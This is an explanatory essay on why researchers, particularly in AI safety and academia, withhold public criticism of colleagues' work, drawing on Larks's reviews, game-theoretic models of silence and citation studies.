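# Social and reputational pressure against criticising research in one's own community

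## What does it mean to discourage criticism of one's own field?

Researchers often think a colleague's work is poor but keep the opinion to themselves or share it only with friends. They usually stay quiet because they expect that speaking up would cause resentment or harm their own standing, not because anyone has ordered them to. This happens in universities, in companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and in the communities that study the risks of AI. It matters especially in AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to find out whether they do.

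A reviewer writing as Larks described the habit from inside the AI safety field in 2021. Larks had assessed AI safety organisations for donors every year since 2016, comparing each one's output with its budget much as a securities analyst would. The 2021 edition included a short passage on poor-quality research. Larks wrote that the field had gained respect and money, which had attracted new researchers but also a considerable amount of weak work. Many papers, for example, amounted to proposing to let machine learning work out ethics. Larks thought peer review, in which a journal or conference asks other specialists to assess a paper before accepting it, was extremely bad at dealing with the problem.

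The standard response to weak research was to ignore it. This takes little effort and annoys nobody, and Larks thought that most sciences did the same except in extreme cases such as opposition to vaccines. But Larks doubted that it was wise. Enough weak work might damage the field's reputation, put off capable newcomers and use up scarce funding. Ignoring a bad paper also leaves each reader to work out alone that it is bad, and Larks doubted that all of them would. Larks had several times seen respected people take seriously work that Larks found pointless. Larks had also several times learned, only by chance, that respected people had persuasive arguments that work Larks admired was very bad. Someone outside the right social circles might never hear such criticism.

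After making this case, Larks mostly declined to act on it. Larks disliked unilateral action, admitted to a somewhat selfish aversion to conflict, and promised to keep largely to a "non-aggression convention", departing from it only by stating openly that it existed.

This is the testimony of one person, who named no offending papers and warned readers of undisclosed conflicts of interest that could involve any organisation in the review. It is good evidence that a very well-read observer saw such a convention and felt pressure to follow it, but it is no evidence of how many others did. The convention also had limits, since Larks objected elsewhere in the review to particular arguments by named researchers. For instance, Larks complained that an essay by Andrew Critch did not explain how competition among AI-run firms would end in human extinction. Such objections are compatible with the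 convention, because Larks evidently thought the essay worth discussing. Reviewers who follow the convention leave out work they think too weak to discuss, so their harshest judgements may be the least likely to be published.

Readers also could not infer those judgements from what Larks left out. Larks apologised for overlooking useful work through lack of time, and covered only a sample of the papers from the most prolific institutes. A paper might be missing because it was bad or because Larks had not got to it. Larks later stopped producing the reviews, and *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a subsequent survey of the field, is not mainly intended to guide donations.

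### Public criticism, private feedback and self-censorship

Public criticism is a negative judgement, with reasons, of a piece of research or a research group, published where anyone can read it. A critical journal comment or blog post qualifies. A remark that a laboratory's work is worthless, made without an argument, does not qualify, however many people see it. Private feedback is criticism given only to the authors, their managers or their funders. Self-censorship means withholding a view because of the expected reaction, without being ordered to.

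*Self-censorship in academia* (Kováts and Rónay, 2025), a policy brief for the Council of Europe, defines self-censorship more broadly. The motives it lists include fear of sanctions, but also the belief that speaking would change nothing, the wish to protect other people or the group, and personal advantage, which includes avoiding extra work. On the narrower definition, a researcher who skips writing a critique purely to save time has not self-censored. Larks's two reasons for ignoring weak work therefore differ, since only the wish not to annoy people is about how others will react. In practice the two reasons are hard to separate, because a researcher who expects an angry reply has to check every line, which makes the critique take longer to write.

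Silence alone is weak evidence of self-censorship. Kováts and Rónay point out that observers often cannot tell self-censorship from conformity, obedience, strategic silence or the lack of any opinion. People may also get so used to censoring themselves that they stop noticing it, or they may find a respectable explanation for it afterwards. Showing that someone has self-censored requires evidence of the view they held and of why they withheld it.

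A referee may advise a journal to reject a paper, explain why in a confidential report, and later find the same paper, flaws intact, in a different journal. The report was private feedback, sent through an editor. If the referee now says nothing because the authors may one day judge the referee's own grant applications, that is self-censorship. A referee who says nothing because the first journal forbids disclosure of its reports has a formal but incomplete reason, since the rule protects the report and the referee could still write a fresh critique of the published version. A referee who never notices the second publication isn't withholding criticism.

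An employee of an AI company who tells a manager that a safety test is badly designed has given private feedback. If the employee then resigns and never mentions the test in public, the reason may be a non-disparagement agreement, a contract term that forbids a person, usually a former employee, to criticise a company. That restriction is contractual. An employee who has no such agreement but stays quiet for fear of losing a good reference is self-censoring. In both cases, the public doesn't hear the criticism.

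The people whose low opinions reached Larks by chance are harder to classify. They had reasons that Larks found persuasive, but had not put them where an ordinary reader would come across them. It is not known whether the authors ever heard them. Such criticism passes between acquaintances without becoming public criticism or private feedback. Larks noted in the same review that much of the field's discussion took place in private online documents, most of which Larks could not open. Well-connected researchers can use such criticism to decide what to read and whom to hire, but newcomers cannot find it and the authors cannot respond to it.

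### Censorship, dangerous information and taboo

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as action meant to stop particular ideas from reaching an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. They call it hard when a body such as a government, university or journal uses its power to block an idea, and soft when people use or threaten social punishment, such as ostracism or damage to a reputation. Someone who wants to criticise a colleague's paper seldom meets hard censorship. Soft censorship is more relevant, because the idea being suppressed can itself be a criticism. A mentor who warns a student that attacking a senior professor's results would end the student's career is applying soft censorship, perhaps out of kindness. But people can hold back without being warned, and Larks reported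 no threat from anyone.

According to Clark and colleagues, a journal that rejects a paper for failing to meet ordinary standards has not censored it. By the same reasoning, telling readers that a study is badly done is not an attempt to suppress it. But judgements of quality are flexible, so criticism can serve as cover for censorship. Clark and colleagues cite a study by Ceci and colleagues of the ethics boards that approve research proposals. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. They justified the rejections with plausible concerns, such as small samples, which they did not apply consistently. This risk is one reason to require public critics to state their grounds, so that other people can check them.

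Researchers also keep quiet when the information itself could do harm. In one well-known case, people disagreed over whether to publish experiments that showed how to alter the H5N1 influenza virus so that it spreads through the air between mammals. *Scientometric analyses of studies on the role of innate variation*, a paper on athletic performance, treats this dispute as an example of "forbidden knowledge". Larks thought it best for AI safety researchers to withhold results that might help others build more powerful AI, but conceded that this makes things difficult for funders. Funders can't tell a careful researcher from an idle one without reading the work. Very little criticism is dangerous in this way. Explaining why a safeguard fails might teach people to defeat it, but pointing out that an experiment lacked a control group doesn't help anyone do harm.

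Much of the writing on self-censorship among academics concerns politically charged conclusions. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* surveyed professors about ten such conclusions, on subjects including evolved sex differences and racial bias in academia. More conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten, with modest correlations of 0.20 to 0.35. A professor who withholds one of these conclusions expects moral or political anger at what it implies about the world, whereas a researcher who says that a colleague's benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) measures the wrong thing risks trouble with the colleague and the colleague's friends. Figures on taboos are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary criticism goes unspoken, even if some researchers feel both pressures.

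### Organised scepticism and confidential peer review

A long tradition in sociology treats critical scrutiny as part of what makes science work. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists hold to be binding. Universalism means judging claims by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes them. Communism, in Merton's sense, means that findings belong to the whole community and that secrecy violates the norm. Disinterestedness means that the institution rewards honest inquiry and punishes dishonesty, whatever a scientist's private motives. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement while scrutinising beliefs with detachment, using empirical and logical criteria. Merton called it "both a methodological and an institutional mandate", so it is a duty of science as an institution as well as a habit of careful individuals.

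Merton's remarks on organised scepticism are brief and deal mostly with the friction it causes between science and churches, governments or business. Combined with universalism, it also applies to a colleague's paper, because scientists are to examine claims critically whoever makes them, friends included. Merton clearly assumed that they did. He attributed the rarity of fraud in science to "rigorous policing" by fellow experts rather than to unusual honesty among researchers. He also mentioned the chemist Henry Cavendish, whom the writer Aldous Huxley judged selfish and anti-social for leaving important discoveries unpublished. A researcher who finds a serious error in a published paper and tells no one is also withholding a finding from other scientists.

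Merton inferred the norms of science partly from the indignation scientists show when someone violates them. Quietly ignoring a bad paper provokes almost no indignation, and few people would call a researcher anti-social for doing it. By Merton's method, then, the duty to criticise looks weaker than the duty to publish.

The duty to criticise is historically separate from peer review, so peer review may not be enough to fulfil it. *Scientific Autonomy, Public Accountability, and the Rise of "Peer Review"* (Baldwin, 2018) shows that outside referees remained an optional part of journal editing for much of the twentieth century, and that scientists came to see peer review as central only late in that century, after Merton's essay. *On the essential role of organized skepticism* (Hallonsten, 2022) uses "organized skepticism" for a range of social patterns throughout scientific practice, so refereeing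 can be only a part of it.

Merton returned to the subject in 1971 with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* used the archives of *The Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, from 1948 to 1956. The journal accepted about four papers in five, a fair number of them after revision. Referees approved between 58 and 60 per cent of papers, whether the referee ranked above, level with or below the author. These findings were favourable to referees and showed that they were scrutinising papers seriously. But Zuckerman and Merton also observed that referees' judgements normally go only to the editor and usually the author, whereas anyone can read book reviews and review articles.

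That difference matters most to readers from outside the speciality. Zuckerman and Merton argued that as science divides into narrower fields, fewer people can assess any given paper, while many more in neighbouring fields want to use it. These readers rely on referees to judge the paper for them, but learn only that it was published. They do not see which objections the referees raised, how the authors answered them or which ones the editor overruled. If a journal rejects the paper, they learn nothing, and if a less demanding journal then accepts it, they see the same mark of approval that a sound paper would carry. Zuckerman and Merton repeated the biologist Max Delbrück's joke that volumes of essays honouring senior scholars, which have no referees, exist to publish manuscripts that have often been rejected.

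Some editors now doubt that confidential peer review deserves the trust readers place in it. After about a decade of editing journals, Vazire (2021) wrote in *Opening the Black Box of Peer Review* that reviewers often don't check basic matters, such as whether a paper's numbers can be reproduced from its data. Vazire wants journals to publish referees' reports and editors' decision letters, which they can do without naming referees. Journals that publish reviews often leave out those of rejected papers. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) note in *The present and future of peer review* that *Meta-Psychology* publishes every step of a review as it occurs, while *Collabra: Psychology* releases the history only of papers it accepts. Under the *Collabra* policy, a referee's objections to a rejected paper would stay hidden even if another journal later published the paper.

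Still, a single hidden rejection should not count for too much. Aczel and colleagues cite an analysis of 45 studies in which two reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript had an average correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A reader would therefore learn little from knowing only that one referee disliked a paper. The referee's reasons would be more useful, because a reader can check them against the paper, but confidential review keeps them hidden. Readers can find such reasons in post-publication review, which is criticism published after a paper appears, for example in a journal comment, on a blog or on the website PubPeer. Such review depends on someone being willing to criticise the paper in public.

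### The communities and their main funder

Academic researchers often depend on the colleagues they might criticise for decisions on their papers, grants and promotions. Staff at AI companies also answer to an employer. Larks said in 2021 that a growing share of the best safety work was coming from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a critic of that work may be criticising their employer's product or a competitor's.

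Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, was an early and large funder of AI safety research. Its members discuss their work on the EA Forum, where Larks's review appeared. Larks also posted the review to LessWrong, an older site devoted to reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a related site for technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. Much AI safety research is posted on these sites without peer review, so readers' comments are the main scrutiny it receives. Posts and formal papers can differ in content. Larks praised one paper on systems that learn by imitation but found its importance hard to see, because the term for the danger it addressed appeared only in the accompanying forum post. Larks suspected that the term was missing from the paper because of the journal or conference reviewers.

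Many of these people depend, directly or indirectly, on one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes that this money has supported. The grant-maker has funded AI safety since 2015. A researcher who publicly calls an AI safety group's work poor may therefore be criticising both a fellow grantee and the judgement of their shared funder.

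## Why do people who want the truth stay quiet?

A researcher who cares about accuracy and knows that a paper is weak can still have good reasons to say nothing. Economists and sociologists have modelled several such reasons, mostly with emergencies, campus politics or revolutions in mind. The models also apply to criticism of research, though some of their assumptions fit it badly.

### The critic pays and the readers gain

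Suppose a researcher notices that a widely read paper rests on a faulty test. A careful critique would take 15 hours to write and would save 200 readers half an hour each, or 100 hours in total. It would save the critic no time, because the critic has already found the flaw. Suppose also that the critic and the paper's authors share a funder, and that the critic sees a 2% chance of losing the funder's goodwill and with it a grant worth 1,800 hours of work. That risk adds an expected loss of 36 hours to the 15 spent writing, for a total of 51 hours.

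A critic who considered only their own interests would not write the critique, but most people care somewhat about others. Without the risk to the grant, the critic should write if they value a reader's hour at least 15% as much as their own. With the risk, they would have to value it at least 51% as much. A small chance of offending a funder therefore more than triples how much the critic must care about readers. Yet research as a whole would lose little if the critic lost the grant, because the funder would probably give the money to someone else.

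A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys, whoever paid for it. The economist Mancur Olson concluded in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of the best supply of such goods. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) quote him in *Let Me, or Let George?* but doubt that this holds for everyone, since unpaid volunteers write Wikipedia and donate blood. In a laboratory, they put students and others in groups of two to eight and gave $10 to all but one member of each group. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that the member left out would receive most of the missing $10. The computer took the money only from the first person to volunteer.

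In one experiment, when helping cost $1 and was anonymous, 22% of people volunteered at the first possible instant, as though they wanted to be the one who helped. The share rose to 36% when the experimenters promised to name the person who paid. When helping cost $4, the shares were 15% anonymously and 19% with the promise of being named. People of this kind probably exist in research too, and they may correct errors without any reward. But fewer people act this way when helping costs more. Public recognition may also work differently for critics, because the volunteers harmed nobody, whereas authors who learn a critic's name know whom to resent.

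### Waiting for someone else to speak

Even people who would gain from a critique may leave it to others. Diekmann (1985) modelled this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, drawing on psychological work on why witnesses to an emergency fail to help. Suppose n researchers have all noticed that a benchmark is faulty, and each would gain b if someone exposed it. Whoever exposes it loses c, which is less than b, so a researcher who was the only one to notice would always speak. When others have noticed too, each would prefer that someone else did it.

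If the researchers cannot coordinate, the natural solution is for each to stay silent with the same probability, q. Speaking always gives a payoff of b − c. Staying silent gives b unless all n − 1 others are silent too, so its average payoff is b(1 − q^(n−1)). Researchers will choose at random between the two only if these payoffs are equal, which requires q^(n−1) = c/b. So q is (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody speaks is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

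If the personal loss from speaking (c) is half the benefit each researcher gets when anyone speaks (b), two researchers each stay silent half the time, and nobody speaks in 25% of cases. With ten researchers, each is silent about 93% of the time, and nobody speaks in about 46% of cases. This share never rises above 50%, however large the group, so most of the increase comes from the first few people added. However many colleagues could speak instead, each researcher receives b − c on average, the same as from simply speaking.

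Laboratory results support the individual temptation to wait more strongly than the prediction that large groups fail more often. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) analysed the choices of 301 students. Among those whose cost of acting was half the benefit, 39% held back in pairs (50% predicted) and 72% held back in groups of five (84% predicted). If people chose independently at those rates, nobody would act in about 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, a much smaller rise than the theory implies. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2019) tested groups of 3 to about 100 and found no steady relation between group size and a person's willingness to act.

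Real critics also face unequal risks. A tenured professor, for example, risks less than a student. Diekmann's equations oddly imply that the person with the lower cost of acting should be more likely to hold back, but in pairs, people did the opposite. When one student's cost was 10 and the other's was 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5% of the students with the low cost held back, compared with 81% of those with the high cost. The large difference solved the problem by making it obvious who ought to act. A small difference may not be enough. In groups of five, where one person's cost was 40 and the others' was 50, 70% of the people with the slightly lower cost held back, compared with 44% of the others.

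In Diekmann's model, everyone chooses at once and one volunteer is enough. In practice, researchers can wait to see whether someone else speaks, and a single critique may not convince anyone. Speaking may also be less risky when several people do it, since the criticised authors cannot easily retaliate against all of them. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian, 2025) showed that if the burden on each volunteer falls steeply enough as more people volunteer, a larger group can be more likely to act.

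### Criticism as a sign of hostility

People withhold some criticism that would take only ten minutes to write because of what readers would conclude about them. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury (1994) argued that listeners cannot see a speaker's values, so they ask what type of person would say such a thing. He assumed that the members most faithful to a community's values are, by and large, those who most want to remain in good standing, and that the community excludes people who speak in ways that offend its values. It follows that someone who speaks offensively is more likely than the average member to be unfaithful, because faithful members have more to lose. This inference is statistically sound even when it is unfair to a particular speaker.

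In a hypothetical community of 100 members, 10 are hostile to it. When a group inside the community publishes a weak paper, hostile members criticise it 80% of the time and loyal members 20% of the time, so on average 8 hostile and 18 loyal members speak. The probability that a critic is hostile is then 8/26, or 31%, three times the rate in the whole community. Some loyal critics notice that critics are suspected of hostility, and they stop. If loyal members now speak only 5% of the time, there are 4.5 loyal critics to 8 hostile ones, and the probability that a critic is hostile rises to 64%. That further deters the remaining loyal critics. Members who say nothing look very safe, since fewer than 3% of them are hostile.

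Loury saw this process in the 1980s campaign for American universities to sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. Some liberal college presidents doubted that selling would help black South Africans, but they cared most about being seen to oppose racism, so they gave in early. The presidents who kept resisting increasingly had little record of supporting progressive causes, so resistance became an accurate sign of indifference. Loury did not claim the policy was wrong, only that universities often adopted it without a proper debate. The account is plausible, but Loury did not measure how many presidents privately had such doubts.

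A good record does not always protect a speaker. Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, resigned in 1988 after a speech on the fiftieth anniversary of the Kristallnacht attacks on Jews. In it, he described in a matter-of-fact tone how ordinary Germans had once admired Hitler. Nobody accused him of antisemitism, and reviewers found nothing untrue in the speech. According to one analyst, he relied so much on his reputation as a friend of Israel that he did not clearly separate his own views from those he described.

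Loury's first assumption is doubtful in research, because the scientists who care most about accuracy, supposedly their community's central value, are not necessarily the ones most anxious to be liked. His second assumption also fails in communities that treat criticism as a service.

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) used a formal model to reach a harsher conclusion. In the model, an adviser with imperfect information reports to a decision-maker, who later learns the truth and asks for advice again. The adviser may share the decision-maker's goals or may be biased towards one answer. One of Morris's examples is a referee whom a journal editor suspects of favouring a paper, and the same reasoning applies if the editor suspects hostility.

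Criticising a paper harms a critic's reputation even when the criticism is right, though less than when it is wrong. Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a referee is hostile. A fair referee judges papers correctly 80% of the time and reports honestly, while a hostile one calls every paper weak. If the referee calls a paper weak and it proves to be weak, the editor should raise the probability of hostility to 12%. If the paper proves to be sound, the probability rises to 36%. A favourable report lowers it to zero, even if the report is wrong.

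A fair referee may therefore praise a weak paper now to be believed later. The wish to give useful advice in future is enough to cause this, even in a referee who isn't vain or afraid of losing a job. Morris proved that if the later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the first report carries no information. Suspicion of bias also has benefits, because biased advisers moderate their reports and the decision-maker sometimes finds out who they are. Morris could not say in general whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice.

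The result depends on editors suspecting bias in only one direction. If they also suspect that some referees flatter their friends, praise no longer proves that a referee is fair, and honest reporting can continue. The result also depends on referees being unable to prove what they saw. By this reasoning, pointing out an arithmetic error that anyone can check should be safer than saying that a research programme is unpromising.

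*Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows that people may withhold a fact even when they can prove it. In its model, people can withhold facts but cannot invent them. They still withhold a fact if they care enough about their reputation and if biased people are more likely to have such facts. For example, a researcher who shows that another group's published numbers don't add up may have to explain why they checked. In the model, committing in advance to publish whatever turns up removes the problem when reputation matters enough, because publishing no longer looks like a choice to do harm.

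### Private doubts that never add up

People also decide whether to speak by guessing how many others will. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. Sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted that it would succeed.

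Kuran attributed the surprise to preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private view in public because of social pressure. In Kuran's model, each person publicly sides with the government or the opposition, and the social rewards of joining a side grow with the number of people already on it. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so each person weighs these rewards against the discomfort of misrepresenting a private view. Someone who dislikes the government therefore keeps supporting it in public until they expect the opposition to be large enough. Granovetter (1978) had called this point a "threshold" in a model of riots, defining it as the proportion of the group that a person must see join before joining too.

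In a hypothetical field, ten researchers all privately think a benchmark is worthless. One would say so alone, a second would do so after one other person had, a third after two, and so on up to the tenth, who would wait for nine. All ten end up speaking. Another field is identical except that the second researcher needs to hear two critics instead of one, so the first researcher speaks and nobody follows. An observer counting public critics would conclude that everyone in the first field rejects the benchmark but only a tenth of the second field does, although private opinion is the same in both. If one outsider then criticises the benchmark, the count in the second field reaches two and the other nine researchers follow in turn.

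This is why opinion can appear to change overnight when few people have changed their minds, and why the timing is hard to predict. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a version of Granovetter's threshold model in which he drew groups of 100 at random from the same population. Small differences between the groups made participation stop spreading at very different levels.

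People can also misjudge what others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately doubt something but think the others accept it. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, found misjudgements of this sort in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text. They surveyed 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible, asking for their own opinions and how they expected others to answer. Respondents greatly overestimated how many people in their field believed benchmarks were useful. A majority also agreed that most published research in the field was of dubious scientific value.

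The survey does not show that fear caused the mistakes. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers learn about their field from people similar to themselves and from social media, which amplifies prominent voices. Whatever the cause, a potential critic who wrongly expects to be alone has more reason to stay quiet. A public critique can correct this by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the doubt, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Many private conversations may inform the same people without creating common knowledge.

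Kuran's model exaggerates the pressure on most researchers because it includes no reward for staying neutral. A researcher can usually avoid mentioning a poor paper without praising it. This silence is not strictly preference falsification, which would require something like citing the paper as solid evidence while privately thinking it worthless. A sudden wave of criticism also doesn't prove that everyone in it had hidden doubts, because once critics are in the majority, social rewards favour criticism and some people may join for that reason.

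### What readers can infer from silence

One objection to all of these explanations is that if everyone knows researchers ignore bad papers, readers should be able to infer from silence that a paper is bad. Economists make a similar argument about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. A seller with excellent goods will prove it, so buyers assume that the other sellers' goods are worse. The next best seller then has a reason to provide proof, and eventually only the worst stay silent.

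Research seldom meets the conditions for this argument. Nobody has to comment on a paper, and most potential commentators have not read it. Silence points to a bad opinion only if it is more common after weak papers than after sound ones. Suppose readers believe, before hearing any comment, that 30% of papers are weak. The same silence can then mean three different things:

| How people comment | Silence after a sound paper | Silence after a weak paper | Chance that an ignored paper is weak |
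|---|---|---|---|
| They often praise good work and rarely criticise | 40% | 90% | 49% |
| They rarely comment on anything | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| They rarely praise but usually criticise weak work | 95% | 20% | 8% |

If people in a field praise good work freely, silence about a paper is a bad sign. Similarly, a job reference that describes a candidate's punctuality but not their research is damaging, because referees normally praise good research. Silence is reassuring if criticism is common, but readers can learn nothing from it if people rarely comment. A newcomer who does not know which of these describes the field cannot interpret silence correctly. Insiders can do better because they know who has read the paper and what those people usually praise.

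The inference also becomes less reliable once people rely on it. If authors treat silence as an insult, a colleague who wants to avoid trouble must praise the paper, and praise becomes weaker evidence of quality. Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, makes the related point that apparent agreement can lose its value as evidence when many people respond to the same pressures. Even when the inference is correct, readers don't learn why colleagues judged the paper as they did.

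### Who speaks

The explanations lead to different predictions about who will criticise. If the main obstacle is that critics take on the risk and effort while others benefit, criticism should come from people who face little risk or extra work, such as researchers with secure jobs, people who don't need the authors' funder, and people who found the flaw during work they were already doing. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism community, has observed that critics with less to lose speak most. Rivals should also be common among the critics, since they gain from a competitor's embarrassment.

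If researchers are waiting for each other to criticise, a specialised paper with one obvious expert critic should attract criticism more reliably than its small readership suggests. A famous paper that hundreds of people could criticise may have to wait for someone with unusually little to lose. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) found that when people differ in how much they lose by volunteering, and each knows only their own loss, very large groups do about as well as a single person with the lowest possible loss. This is encouraging only if someone in the group can criticise with almost nothing to lose, and there may be no such person in a field where everyone depends on the same few funders.

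If readers take criticism as a sign of hostility, the people who still criticise should mostly be either hostile people with no standing to lose or members whose loyalty nobody doubts. In the example of the 100 members, if readers had thought a particular member only 1% likely to be hostile, criticism from that member would raise the figure to just 4%. Newcomers have more to fear because readers know little about them. Kuran's model implies that the people with the strongest private objections speak first, often to no effect, and that the rest either follow in a rush or stay quiet.

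The expected reaction also affects how harshly people speak. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority that punishes dissent above some limit. If every offence brings the same penalty, only bold people with strong objections exceed the limit. If the penalty grows with the strength of the dissent and the authority misses some offences, people with mild objections state them openly, while people with severe objections soften theirs. Colleagues don't enforce a policy as an authority does, but their resentment probably grows with the severity of the criticism. If so, readers can expect many small objections in print, some from people who privately think the whole project is worthless.

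## How much criticism do academics hold back?

Withheld criticism leaves no record, so researchers can only study it indirectly, by counting published criticism, looking at who writes it, and asking academics what they hold back.

### Negative citations and critical letters

The best measurement comes from immunology. *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl, 2015) examined the 762,355 citations in 15,731 articles that the *Journal of Immunology* published between 1998 and 2007. Immunologists read 15,000 passages containing a citation and marked the citation as negative if it reported a failure to replicate an earlier result, or a disagreement or inconsistency with earlier results or theory. A simple statistical classifier trained on these examples then judged the remaining citations by their wording.

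The classifier found 18,304 negative citations, or 2.4% of the total. The average article cited 48 papers and made just over one negative citation, but these were concentrated in 31% of the articles. About 7% of the 146,891 cited papers received at least one. A manual check of 2,860 citations in mathematics papers found a similar rate of 1.7%.

Most of these citations were probably mild. A typical one was a statement that a paper's findings differed from those of another group, which had detected a certain protein in the cornea. Reporting a different result is not the same as accusing the other group of poor work. About 84% of the negative citations appeared where articles present and discuss their results, compared with 42% of other citations. The share of citations that openly fault someone's methods is therefore probably well below 2.4%, unless the classifier missed many that were subtly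 worded.

Scientists cite most papers only for background or to credit a method, so a low rate of criticism is not by itself a sign of fear. Estimating how much criticism is missing requires knowing how often authors privately doubted the papers they cited. If they doubted 3% of them, they voiced most of their doubts, but if they doubted 20%, they voiced about one in eight. Authors may also leave out papers they consider worthless, as Larks did, and a count of citations doesn't include those judgements.

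In the first five years after a paper appeared, negative citations were more likely to come from other immunology journals and from people connected to the paper's authors through past collaboration, such as coauthors or coauthors' coauthors. This counts against the simple explanation that scientists hold back criticism mainly because they fear offending people who could help or harm them, since close collaborators should then have been among the quietest. But collaborators also know the work best, and they may be able to mention a conflicting result without causing offence while keeping more serious objections private.

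Scientists working within 150 miles of a paper's authors, by contrast, were less likely to cite it negatively. Catalini and colleagues suggested that scientists may face social consequences for criticising a local colleague in print, and so may give their criticism in person. They also suggested that neighbours who have never collaborated, even indirectly, may work on unrelated problems. Another possibility is that neighbouring laboratories share equipment and training, and so get similar results. Following scientists who change universities would help distinguish between these explanations. If a scientist began to criticise former neighbours soon after moving away, while working on the same problems, social consequences would become the more likely reason.

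Papers that received a negative citation were cited about as often afterwards as similar papers that had not, until a small relative decline appeared after eight years or more. Articles that made negative citations were cited as often as articles that made none. This is mildly reassuring for critics, although citation counts don't measure harms such as lost friendships or hostile grant reviews.

Some journals also publish letters written to criticise a paper. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 of these letters from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and the *Physical Review* journals. The criticised papers tended to be prominent. Their average percentile rank for early citations within their journal was 67.7 in *PNAS* and 54.2 in *Physical Review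 Letters*, compared with the 50 expected if critics had picked papers at random.

Critics did not obviously avoid powerful authors either. The prestige of the authors' universities made no significant difference. In two of the journal groups, papers with senior first authors were more likely to attract a letter than papers with junior ones, though the seniority of the last author, who often leads the laboratory, had no such effect. Fear could still have deterred some critics. Prominent papers have more readers who might find a fault, and editors may prefer letters about well-known work, so these papers could attract more letters even if fear prevented some.

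Chen and colleagues found no evidence that a critical letter changed how often other scientists cited the paper it criticised, or affected the later output and citations of that paper's authors. The letters received a small fraction of the citations that their targets did, mostly from specialists in the same area. A scientist may therefore reasonably expect a letter to change nothing and decide not to write one. Readers still lose the criticism, even though this is not self-censorship in the narrow sense.

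### Contrasting citations in AI research

*Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 132,913 citations in 1,746 papers from the main natural language processing conferences of 2025. A language model classed 21% of the citations as supporting, 60% as neutral mentions and 19% as contrasting. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of three human readers.

The last figure is eight times the rate in immunology, but AI researchers are not necessarily eight times as critical. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as contrasting if it named a competing approach or a baseline, meaning an earlier method that the new paper tries to outperform. AI researchers routinely report that their system beats several baselines, which promotes their own work and need not imply that anyone made a mistake. Contrasting citations also went to newer and less cited papers than supporting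 citations did, whereas in immunology the negatively cited papers were unusually prominent. This would make sense if many contrasting citations referred to recent competitors.

In Michael and colleagues' survey, a majority held that most of the field's published work is of dubious scientific value. Authors who share this view might be expected to say so more often than the citation figures suggest, but the comparison is loose, since the survey asked about the field as a whole and authors choose which papers to cite. Authors also tended to cite people they were closely connected to through past collaborations, especially when the citation was supportive. Loyalty would produce this pattern, but so would the habit of building on the work one knows best.

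AI writing tools may make published criticism rarer. Liu and colleagues removed each sentence containing a citation and asked six language models to write a replacement, given the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on either side. Between 11% and 17% of the models' citations were contrasting, compared with 19% of the human ones. The models replaced a contrasting citation with another contrasting one 35% to 51% of the time, and with a supportive one 13% to 31% of the time. They replaced a supportive citation with a contrasting one at most 8% of the time.

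The models had to predict an argument they were not shown, whereas a researcher using such a tool can tell it what to say. Newer models may also behave differently from the six tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment suggests that an author who accepts a model's first draft will sometimes praise a paper they would otherwise have challenged, even without social pressure. It does not show that published papers have become milder.

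### What academics say they withhold

Insiders can describe pressures that citation counts don't measure. Jessica Hullman's *Only positive reinforcement for researchers in some fields* (2022) is about human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and visualisation, the study of how to present data graphically. Hullman and a more senior colleague were discussing a talk that one of them was preparing. It would have helped to make a point if the talk had mentioned that some well-known recent work neglected an important part of evaluation. The colleague said that they used to be able to do that but no longer could.

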